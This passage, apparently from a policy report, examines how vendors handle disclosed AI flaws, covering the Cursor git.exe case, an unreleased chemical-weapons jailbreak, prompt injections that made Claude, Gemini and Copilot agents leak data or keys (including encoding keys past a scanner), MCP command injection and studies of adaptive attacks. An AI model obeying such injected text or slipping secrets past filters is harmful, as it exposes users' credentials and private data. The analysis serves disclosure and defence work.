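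Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors say how they treat AI flaws, and nine of them, including Google and Anthropic, actively invite reports. The 115 "silent" vendors, including Cursor, have policies that don't mention AI. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of them may be young firms that never considered the question.

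A disclosure policy doesn't show whether the vendor reads the reports it receives. Vendors that never mention AI in their policies may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, for example, had patched a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also could not see the terms of private bounties. Of the policies that mention AI, 65 percent promise a response within some period, but the texts don't show how often vendors keep that promise. Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 better show what happens to a report after it arrives.

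### Cursor and the planted program

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI products, found on 15 December 2025 that Cursor could run a stranger's program as soon as a developer opened a project on Windows. Cursor looked for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, in several places, including the project's own folder. If that folder contained a file called git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking. When Mindgard put a copy of the Windows calculator, renamed git.exe, in a project, Cursor kept opening more calculators for as long as the project stayed open.

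Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* points out that the attack needed no prompt injection or jailbreak. Cursor's AI played no part in it. This was an ordinary bug with an ordinary fix, which Cursor could have made well within 90 days.

Mindgard emailed Cursor's published security address the same day. An automatic reply should have invited Mindgard to Cursor's private bug bounty program on HackerOne, but the automation failed. Mindgard followed up three days later and again got no reply. In January, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor. Cursor's head of security then sent the invitation manually, and Mindgard resubmitted the report on 15 January.

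The bounty programme closed the report the next day as "Informative" and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the attack and reopened the report that same day. On 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details.

After that, Mindgard received no substantive reply. It asked for updates in February, March and April and wrote directly to the head of security. On 1 June it told HackerOne that it intended to publish. It published on 14 July, 211 days after the first report and 175 days after 20 January, when Cursor certainly had the report. Even the shorter wait was almost twice the usual disclosure period.

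Mindgard's post gives two figures for how many versions Cursor released in the meantime, "197+" and "more than 70". It doesn't explain the difference, though the counts may start from different dates or cover different kinds of release. Either way, Cursor had plenty of chances to ship a small change.

### Who is responsible for a malicious project

Cursor replied publicly only after Mindgard had published. It told the news site Dark Reading that the report fell outside both its bounty and its definition of a security issue, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the report was out of scope for the bounty. Both statements rest on what Cursor calls a shared responsibility model, in which customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into the editor, and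 Cursor gives them controls to manage the risk.

Cursor recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. It also described the danger as limited, because the attack works only on Windows and only if the planted file has exactly the right name and sits in the project's top folder. The attacker chooses the file's name and location, so those two conditions offer little protection. Cursor accepted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner.

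Mindgard answered that developers open unfamiliar projects every day to review code or investigate bugs, and expect to read them without running them. Workspace Trust is off by default, and its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard also said Cursor had not shown that the setting would stop this attack, which happens while the project is still loading. The makers of several Git tools had treated the same mistake as their own bug and fixed it by making the tools look for Git only in trusted locations.

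Mindgard has the better argument here. Customers can share responsibility for a risk if the software shows them that they are taking one, but Cursor's users got no warning that opening a folder might run a program. The trust check had problems too. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that Cursor fixed a flaw that let a project run commands before the check took place. Cursor fixed it in three days and then closed the report as informative, so researchers can't tell from that label whether a fix is coming.

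Mindgard also had a commercial interest in publicizing the flaw. In its first post, it argues that AI products need continuous security testing, which it sells, and it ends the second by offering readers a free checklist for managing AI risk. This gave it a reason to make the flaw sound as alarming as possible. But HackerOne reproduced the attack and Cursor never denied that it worked, so the commercial interest is more likely to have affected Mindgard's tone than its facts. Such interests are common among researchers who report flaws. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, described attacks on Cursor's command-line tool and three rival products. Some of the attacks began when a developer opened a project. Their employer, Cymulate, added the attacks to its own testing product.

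### A fix that nobody announced

Cursor may have fixed the flaw the day before Mindgard published. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the patch came out shortly before Mindgard's post. In the Cursor forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer cited press reports in which a company spokesperson said that Cursor had "addressed" the issue on 13 July. The customer's security team had suspended use of Cursor and wanted a statement from the company itself, because the team's reviewers would not accept news articles as proof of a fix.

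Cursor staff first sent the customer a link to the statement on shared responsibility, which didn't yet mention a code change. The customer's tests suggested that the planted file no longer ran. Cursor later confirmed in the same thread that it had changed how the editor finds Git, and conceded that the criticism of its communication was fair. In August it updated its statement to mention the fix and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor now looks up Git itself and rejects any copy in the project folder, much as Mindgard had recommended.

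The security company VulnCheck published the flaw's CVE record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), on 17 July. The record rates the flaw as high severity but lists only one affected version and no fixed one, so a company running a newer version could not tell from it whether that version was safe.

If the date of 13 July is right, Cursor finished the repair 42 days after Mindgard announced its plan to publish. Before that, Cursor had left the report unanswered for more than four months. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted the work, though Cursor has not said when the work began. If Cursor had told Mindgard on 13 July that a patch was out, Mindgard might have withheld the details while users installed it, as Project Zero does for 30 days. Instead, the attack became public about a day after the patch, and there was no advisory telling users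 to update.

### Three reports to AI developers

xAI, now SpaceXAI, was silent for even longer after Rich Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak for chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address that the company's bounty lists for model problems, but heard nothing after an automated reply in October 2025. About ten months later, in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave made the episode public, describing the kind of harm and the lack of a response but not the jailbreak itself.

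They also tried the reporting tools that Google offers for its models in place of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. One is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, and another is a form for unlawful content that doesn't guarantee any action. Neither lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works. Google says it has no such programme because fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

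Anthropic ruled on a report from Johann Rehberger but later withdrew the ruling. On 25 October 2025 he reported that injected instructions could make Claude collect a user's private data, save it in a file and upload the file to an attacker's account. The data could include past conversations, which Claude could access through its memory feature. The upload went through Anthropic's own file storage interface using the attacker's access key, so blocking every outside website would not have stopped it, though checking that the key belonged to the user probably would have.

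Anthropic closed Rehberger's data leak report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek. Rehberger published his findings, and by 30 October Anthropic had told him that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025) records this correction and Anthropic's explanation that the mistake was due to a "process hiccup".

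The reversal settled how Anthropic should classify the flaw but did not itself fix it. In January 2026 PromptArmor reported a leak through the same file interface in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that giving Claude network access could expose data. That warning helps careful administrators, but it doesn't mean users had agreed to the upload to a stranger's account.

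Google's response to a flaw in Antigravity is harder to classify. Mindgard found the flaw within 24 hours of the coding tool's launch and reported it on 19 November 2025. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes how a malicious project could install a backdoor that ran every time the user started Antigravity, whichever project they opened. The backdoor remained even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled the program. Users first had to mark the project as trusted, but they couldn't use Antigravity without doing so.

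Mindgard published its post about the flaw on 25 November, according to its summary page, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025). Google replied the same day, after the post appeared, that the responsible product team now had a report, according to Briefly's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity*. The reply shows that Google took up the report, but Google did not promise to fix the flaw, and the reply doesn't establish that it had earlier refused and then changed its mind.

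Whether Google had already declined to act matters because Mindgard waited only six days to publish, compared with 211 for Cursor. There was little to wait for if Google had declined, but six days was too short for almost any repair if it was still considering the report. Mindgard could fairly say that people were installing a new product without knowing the risk, and that uninstalling it would not remove the backdoor. But Mindgard could have warned users about untrusted projects and given Google more time before explaining the attack.

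| Flaw | Reported | Vendor's position before publication | Published | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted program in Cursor | 15 December 2025 | Closed as out of scope, reopened, then no answer | 14 July 2026 | Cursor confirmed a fix, reportedly made on 13 July |
| Universal jailbreak at xAI | October 2025 | Automated reply only | August 2026, without the method | No known response |
| Data leak from Claude | 25 October 2025 | Closed as a model safety issue | By 30 October 2025 | Anthropic ruled it in scope |
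| Backdoor in Antigravity | 19 November 2025 | Unclear | 25 November 2025 | Google passed it to the product team |

### Whether a won't-fix ruling ends the embargo

An embargo gives the vendor time to prepare a fix. If the vendor refuses to make one, the secrecy has no end date, and users can protect themselves only if someone tells them about the flaw. A vendor that calls the behaviour intended also has a weak claim to secrecy, since customers ought to know how a product is meant to behave. Project Zero publishes at once after a refusal, and Rehberger follows a similar rule. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he described five problems and held others back until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or let the deadline pass.

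Without such a rule, a vendor could keep a flaw secret for good by rejecting the report. Some bounty terms already allow this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers may then publish everything anyway, for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix.

The argument against publishing after a refusal is that the people an attacker might target are as exposed as they were before it, and publication may bring them more attackers. The vendor may never release a patch, so the extra harm could go on for years.

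Suppose again that a secret flaw does 1 unit of harm a day and a public one does *m* units. If a share *f* of the people at risk protect themselves once they read about it, the daily harm after publication is

harm per day = *m* × (1 − *f*)

Without a fix, publication reduces the harm only if *f*, the fraction of those at risk who act on the warning, exceeds 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the factor by which publication multiplies the damage from attacks. More than 90 percent would have to act if publication made attacks ten times as damaging, and more than half if it doubled the damage.

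Publication can reduce total harm if it leads to a quick fix, even if nobody takes precautions. For example, if a flaw would otherwise stay secret and unfixed for another year, and publication multiplies the daily harm by ten, a complete fix within 36 days still reduces the total. Researchers can't know in advance whether a fix will come that quickly. But vendors do reconsider under public pressure, as Anthropic did within days, and a refusal to fix is a poor predictor of what they will do once customers start asking questions.

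The formula also shows why a jailbreak for chemical weapons needs different treatment. The possible victims are not the chatbot's users, so they can't protect themselves by changing a setting or giving up the product, and *f* is close to zero. Barton-Cooper was right to withhold the method, because the vendor's silence doesn't make it less dangerous. But the fact that a serious report went unanswered is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the company's safeguards or regulate them.

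If a vendor decides not to fix a flaw, the researcher who found it should be free to choose when to publish. The researcher should still base the amount of detail on whether readers can use it to protect themselves and how much it would help an attacker.

Silence is weaker evidence of inaction than a refusal is, because the vendor may be working on a fix without saying so, as Cursor apparently was by July. A finder who hears nothing therefore has more reason to wait out the full deadline than one who is refused. Once the deadline passes, silence can't justify further delay, because the least responsive vendors would then get the longest embargoes.

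### Notice, precautions and detail

The person who closes a report may be wrong. Cursor's bounty programme closed Mindgard's report but reopened it within a day, after Mindgard objected. OpenAI also reopened Adam Uzonyi's report of leaked medical data. These few cases come from researchers who persisted, so they can't show how often reports are wrongly closed, but they do show that the first closure may not be the company's considered view.

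Researchers could catch many such errors by giving a short final notice. They could tell someone senior at the company that the report will become public in two weeks, and ask whether the company stands by its ruling. Rehberger might have got Anthropic's correction before publishing this way, since the company needed five days at most to make it. The delay would do users little harm if no fix was on the way. The researcher should then publish on the stated date unless the vendor commits to a fix. Otherwise, each new review could restart the embargo.

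Mindgard gave a generous 43 days' notice before it published the Cursor flaw. According to its timeline, the notice went to HackerOne, which sent guidance on disclosure two days later. The timeline doesn't list a separate message to Cursor. After a month without results from the usual channel, it would have been sensible to tell Cursor the publication date directly as well.

Mindgard advised companies to set Windows to refuse to run the planted program from the folders where developers keep their projects. It recommended blocking by location rather than by the file's digital fingerprint, because an attacker can easily change the file and so its fingerprint. Individuals could open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Both precautions worked without Cursor's help, which makes the case for publication much stronger than it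 would be for a flaw that users can do nothing about.

There was little detail to hold back about the Cursor flaw, because anyone who learned that Cursor runs a file called git.exe from the project folder knew how to carry out the attack, and users needed the same fact to block it. With the Claude leak, however, a writer could explain that data might leave through Anthropic's file interface and recommend restricting network access without printing the text that hijacked the model. Administrators would lose very little, and an attacker would at least have to write a working prompt.

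Finders should also test the newest version just before they publish. Mindgard wrote that the flaw was still in "the latest tested version" of Cursor but didn't name the version in that passage. If Cursor did release the fix on 13 July, Mindgard might have found it by testing the next morning. It could then have told readers to update, which is far easier than writing rules to block a program.

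## Flaws shared by several companies, 2024 to 2026

Cursor could fix the planted-program flaw alone, but many AI products depend on several companies, which may make it harder to decide who should fix a flaw. For example, a developer might use Cursor with Anthropic's Claude on an employer's code and add a connector that lets the assistant read a bug tracker. If text in a bug report hijacks the assistant, Anthropic could train Claude to resist such text, Cursor could ask for approval before risky actions, the connector's maker could filter what it passes on, and the employer could keep passwords out of the assistant's reach.

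Any of these changes would help, so four parties arguably share responsibility for the flaw. Possibly none of them will accept it, because each can point to something the others should have done. Most model vendors, for example, left it to the companies that built on their models to remove Rehberger's invisible characters.

Identifying the right product to report can be difficult. Longpre and colleagues point out that people use several versions and modes of Claude, through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the reporter to add the rest.

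### One embargo for several companies

Suppose three companies share a flaw and finish their fixes on days 20, 60 and 150. If the finder waits for all of them, the first company's customers go 130 days without an explanation of the update. If the first company explains it on day 20, attackers learn the method while the other two products are still vulnerable. Any participant can end the secrecy for everyone, so the details become public on

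publication day = min(last fix, first disclosure by anyone)

A 90-day deadline limits the wait, but it leaves the third company's customers exposed for 60 days, and the other two companies can do nothing about that.

The example also assumes that the finder knows all three companies. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, says people who report flaws usually spot a problem in one system and don't check who else has it. The vendor that receives the report might know who else is affected, but vendors don't pass reports on by default, and some bug bounties' non-disclosure terms leave it unclear whether the finder may do so. A small company that builds on someone else's model may therefore hear about a flaw only when the details are published,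 if it notices them.

### Three coding agents on GitHub

Aonan Guan, who also reported the sandbox flaws in Claude Code, showed that one method could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three agents worked with GitHub Actions, which runs jobs automatically when something happens in a software project. A stranger can trigger a job by proposing a change (a pull request) or filing a bug report (an issue). Project owners can have an AI agent respond and give it the access keys it needs.

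The attack began with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) explains that the tool copied each pull request's title straight into Claude's prompt. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to list the running programs and their settings, which included the project's keys. Claude posted the list as a security finding on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. The attacker could then change the title to "fix typo" and delete Claude's message, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026).

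Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tried the method on the other two agents. They added a fake "trusted content" section to an issue, and Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in public.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better defended. GitHub removed keys from the settings of commands Copilot ran, scanned its work for text that looked like a key, and blocked connections to unapproved sites. But a related program still had the keys. Guan's command read them from there and encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and Copilot saved the result to GitHub, which was an approved site. The instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a project member who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only a harmless request.

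These attacks didn't threaten every project that used the agents. When a pull request comes from a fork (an outside copy of the project), GitHub Actions by default withholds keys from the jobs it starts, though some owners override this. The Copilot attack also needed a project member to assign the issue.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the report | Accepted it and rated it critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Accepted it | Closed it as a known issue, then reopened it |
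| Payment | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Change to the product | Blocked the command that lists programs | None described | None described; said it was exploring restrictions |
| Change to the documentation | Added security advice | None described | None described |
| CVE identifier or advisory | None | None | None |

Anthropic told Guan that its tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The fix blocked only one command, and Guan names another that reads the same data. In its new documentation, Anthropic also told owners to use the tool only on pull requests they trust and recommended that a person approve any job started by an outsider.

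GitHub first said that it couldn't reproduce the attack and that the issue posed no significant security risk. Guan replied with the list of keys that GitHub's code tried to hide, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then reopened the report and paid, but described the cause as a "previously identified architectural limitation". This is an odd reason for giving customers no notice, because GitHub would have had more time to warn them if it already knew about the limitation.

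Guan first reported the Claude attack in October 2025, and Anthropic paid in November. GitHub paid in March 2026, and Guan published on 15 April, at least 166 days after the first report. This timing is consistent with waiting for the slowest company, though Guan doesn't say that the date depended on GitHub. Publishing in November would have given attackers a method that also worked on Gemini and Copilot.

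That can justify holding back the method, but it doesn't explain why none of the companies issued an advisory. Guan told Lyons that some users had set their projects to keep using a vulnerable version and might never learn of the problem. Anthropic could have told them to update and to require approval for outsiders without publishing the malicious title. It had already stated in its public documentation that the tool was open to prompt injection, so an advisory would have taught attackers little. But it would have reached people who had installed the tool months earlier and had no reason to reread the documentation. None of the companies answered Lyons' questions.

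### Whether the Model Context Protocol has a flaw

With the GitHub agents, each company had a product of its own to change. The security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had a flaw to fix in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI products to tools and data.

In the protocol's stdio mode, the AI product starts the connector as a program on its own machine. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers build on, run the start command given in a settings file. OX found many products that let an outsider change that command. An attacker could enter any command, and the machine would run it before checking whether it had started a working connector.

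OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four methods of attack. In some products, the attacker typed a command into a settings page, which might not require a login. Others allowed only certain programs to run, but one of those programs could start another. Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, changed its own settings after reading a malicious web page. Still others had removed the stdio option from the settings page but accepted it when an attacker edited the request sent to the server.

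OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of how stdio connectors work and that "this design does represent a secure default". It later updated its security policy to advise using such connectors with caution. OX told Anthropic that it planned to publish and, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic didn't object. OX published its findings in April.

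Other developers also placed the responsibility elsewhere. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, said each application's author must check input from untrusted sources. The maintainers of FastMCP, another toolkit, said they were following the protocol. Cursor said a user has to approve any change to the settings file. Google called the problem in its Gemini command-line tool a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

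Anthropic has a good case. A function for starting a program has to run a command, and a developer who lets strangers choose that command has made a mistake possible in almost any programming language. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster (*AI Autopsy*, 2026) that the problem looks more like applications failing to check their input. The headline figure of 150 million downloads doesn't show otherwise, since downloading an SDK is harmless unless an outsider can reach the settings. OX's count of about 7,000 publicly reachable servers is a better guide to the danger, though OX estimates the total at up to 200,000.

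OX's best argument is that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the same problem. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers said, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. Curran partly agrees, warning that leaving the fix to thousands of separate applications will let misconfigurations persist for years. One change to the SDKs could reach many of those applications at their next update.

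It is less clear whether the changes OX wanted would have worked. One was a list of permitted commands built into the SDKs. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already had such a list, and OX got past it by passing a command to npx, a permitted program that can run others. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival way of running AI agents, cites this as proof that application developers can't solve the problem. But the same trick would defeat a list in the SDKs that permitted npx without checking the command passed to it. OX also proposed making developers switch on a mode clearly labelled as dangerous before using commands that can vary. This wouldn't stop a careless developer, but it seems more promising because it would make the risk hard to miss.

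On balance, the developers whose products let strangers change the settings are responsible for the individual flaws, though Anthropic could have made such flaws rarer with little effort. The disclosure timetable also depends on who is responsible. If the protocol is at fault, its owner can prepare one fix for one publication date, but if the applications are at fault, each developer needs a separate report, time to repair its product, and its own advisory.

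OX made more than 30 private reports and also published the general method. It says the weakness affects over 200 open-source projects, so most of them probably got no separate warning. LiteLLM, a tool for switching between models, released a fix, while Upsonic added a warning instead. OX told Muncaster that Windsurf's security team never replied. OX withheld the names of three affected products from the publication, which gave their users some protection, but an attacker who knew the method could test any product that used MCP.

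OX also published inconsistent identifiers for Jaaz, one of the affected products, which would have made the disclosures harder for a company to follow. Its advisory lists Jaaz under CVE-2026-30616, while its main announcement uses a number that belongs to another product, Bisheng.

The Model Context Protocol project requires SDK maintainers who receive a report of a flaw to check whether its other official SDKs have the same one, and to work with their maintainers so that fixes and advisories can come out together. This is sensible for a small group of projects that already cooperate. But the published summary of the policy gives no time limit, and the policy doesn't cover products built on the SDKs, where OX found most of the flaws.

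### Proposals for reporting to everyone at once

CERT/CC had handled flaws in many vendors' products for decades when it wrote a white paper on its AI cases, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, in August 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws within their existing work. CERT/CC's existing 45-day deadline has an exception for repairs that change an established standard, which would apply to MCP if OX is right about it.

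Also in 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a similar process, coordinated flaw disclosure, for the algorithmic flaws that security teams often turn away. It covers safety problems as well as security holes. The proposal's supporters tried out the ideas with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The wider scope matters for shared flaws because a jailbreak may work on several models even if every vendor's security programme excludes it. Accepting such reports doesn't by itself settle when the finder may publish.

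In a March 2025 paper on flaws found by third parties, Shayne Longpre and many co-authors addressed the sharing of flaw reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the paper grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better systems for passing reports on. A standard report could give every recipient the same planned publication date, so that companies could coordinate around it.

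FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build such a system. Its designers compared 12 existing ways of reporting flaws, run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations in some way and three accepted anonymous reports. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this on their forms.

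A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the site sends the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Other reporters fill in between six and 30 fields. The site then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected product. Zhu and colleagues say that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

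The full delivery system wasn't running at launch. Longpre and colleagues describe sending one report to recipients chosen from dozens of organisations, but the July demo delivered reports to only a few that had agreed to take part. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download, so a reporter still has to check who received the report.

FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC may prove its most useful part, because it provides people who look beyond the first vendor, which an automatic mailing list can't do. FLARE-AI can pass a report to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Specialists there review the report and, if they think it is warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their products. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish notes about the flaw.

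FLARE-AI doesn't set its own publication date, and sending one report to several recipients could subject it to incompatible publication timelines. A reporter might select OpenAI (whose bounty requires permission to publish), CERT/CC (which normally publishes after 45 days) and a public incident database. If the database published the report promptly, the flaw would become public before OpenAI or CERT/CC had done much about it. Reporters choose the recipients, so an inexperienced reporter could cause this just by selecting the database.

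Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would manage both the delivery and the timing of jailbreak reports. It would check who submitters are, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all affected AI companies and the relevant government bodies simultaneously. A limited embargo would then give the companies reasonable time to fix their models. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by the companies, and release figures on how quickly each company fixed its models.

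They don't say how long the embargo should last, although they mention past norms of a few months approvingly. They also don't say what should happen if one company is ready in a week and another asks for six months. An organisation that depends on AI companies for its bounty money might find it hard to refuse that request. A published default would help, because a company would then have to ask for an exception and give a reason.

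When Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a clearinghouse in August 2026, the closest thing developers had was an information-sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement more and to publish how often they do. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

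### More recipients and more leaks

All of these proposals run into CISA's warning that larger embargoes leak more easily. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a report, then

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were 2 percent, an invented figure, the chance would be about 6 percent for three recipients, 22 percent for 12 and 45 percent for 30. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by not keeping the reports, but every recipient still gets a copy.

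The increase in risk matters less when outsiders can easily find the flaw anyway. OX lists five earlier reports of the same weakness in products that use MCP, including Cursor. Other researchers had treated each as a separate bug. Not telling the remaining developers would have hidden the weakness from them more effectively than from attackers. A leaked universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could do far more harm, but only a few companies make the most capable models, so few need the full method.

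Companies further down the chain can often protect themselves with much less detail about a flaw. The owner of a GitHub project didn't need to see Guan's malicious title to require a person's approval for any job an outsider starts. A coordinator could have recommended this to users of all three agents while the vendors were still working on their fixes, and a leak of the recommendation would have helped attackers very little.

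## Whether to publish new exploits for flaws that cannot be closed, 2025 and 2026

Vendors can block a working prompt injection once it is reported to them, but none has yet been able to prevent new ones. If that never changes, an embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed will never end, and researchers will need some other reason to withhold an exploit. The evidence that the flaw cannot be fixed is much stronger for language models than for the products built around them.

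### How firmly the evidence supports "cannot be closed"

In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be. He advised organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the task. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had a commercial reason to sound more confident, because Atlas is a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user, but it also had a reason to keep expectations low, because it may have to explain later successful attacks.

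Both statements are forecasts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence from tests of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but their tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. In the new tests, attackers could revise their inputs after seeing how the defence responded. The attackers were software in some tests and more than 500 people in an online competition.

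Most of the defences failed over 90 percent of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, up from 2 percent for old attacks. The success rate against two methods that clarify the user's request in the prompt rose from as low as 1 percent to over 95 percent. The best of four separate detectors still let 71 percent of attacks through. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

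These numbers measure whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds. Single attempts succeed much less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 percent succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't.

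An attack that rarely works on the first attempt is more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in a test of coding agents. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others.

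The newest results show progress, but even the most robust model tested remains vulnerable. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for injections that would make a model use an irrelevant tool. The agents had up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon powered the attackers, the most robust target, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 percent of scenarios, or 87 percent if the attackers had only 150 queries. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in 1 percent.

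Google's older Gemini 3.6 Flash also resisted in only 1 percent of cases, so Google's models have become much harder to hijack. When weaker Gemini models ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every time within 150 queries. Kurakin and colleagues tested the models without the defences that Google adds around them. The tool uses they tried to trigger were harmless, so a model's caution about dangerous actions gave it little help. A complete product with those defences on might resist more attacks.

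Some designs instead limit the damage an attack can do. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model reads untrusted text but cannot change the program's steps (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of a benchmark's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent without CaMeL, and no injection succeeded within the threat model. A malicious email could still make a summary of that email wrong.

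Progent, another such design, checks each use of a tool against rules about what the agent may do. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and that an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, but they tested only one small model with one attack template. In *INFUSE* (2026), adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent produced no clear drop in attack success, and the Progent version reduced the agent's usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models. The adaptations left out much of CaMeL, so the result is mainly evidence that a partial version may not work as well as the original.

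Ordinary code can also stop one particular harm, the leaking of secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter on the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filtering is easier when the developer knows the secrets in advance than when the filter must recognise anything private in a person's email.

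There is therefore strong evidence that no vendor can currently close prompt injection inside the model. Vendors may still be able to make attacks harder or build products that prevent specific kinds of damage. For disclosure, "cannot be closed" means in practice that nobody can name a date for the complete fix.

### Bargury's case against reporting every prompt

In April 2025, Michael Bargury of Zenity argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that blocking a reported prompt does little for users, because somebody will find another, often the same day. In his view, calling the flaw "fixed" then does harm, because it persuades the people who defend a company that the danger has passed.

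Bargury believes a successful prompt injection demonstrates a choice the vendor has made. An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it, and he thinks customers deserve to know how much risk the vendor has accepted on their behalf. In his view, private reporting delays both the vivid examples customers need to judge that risk and the public scrutiny needed to make vendors give up powerful features.

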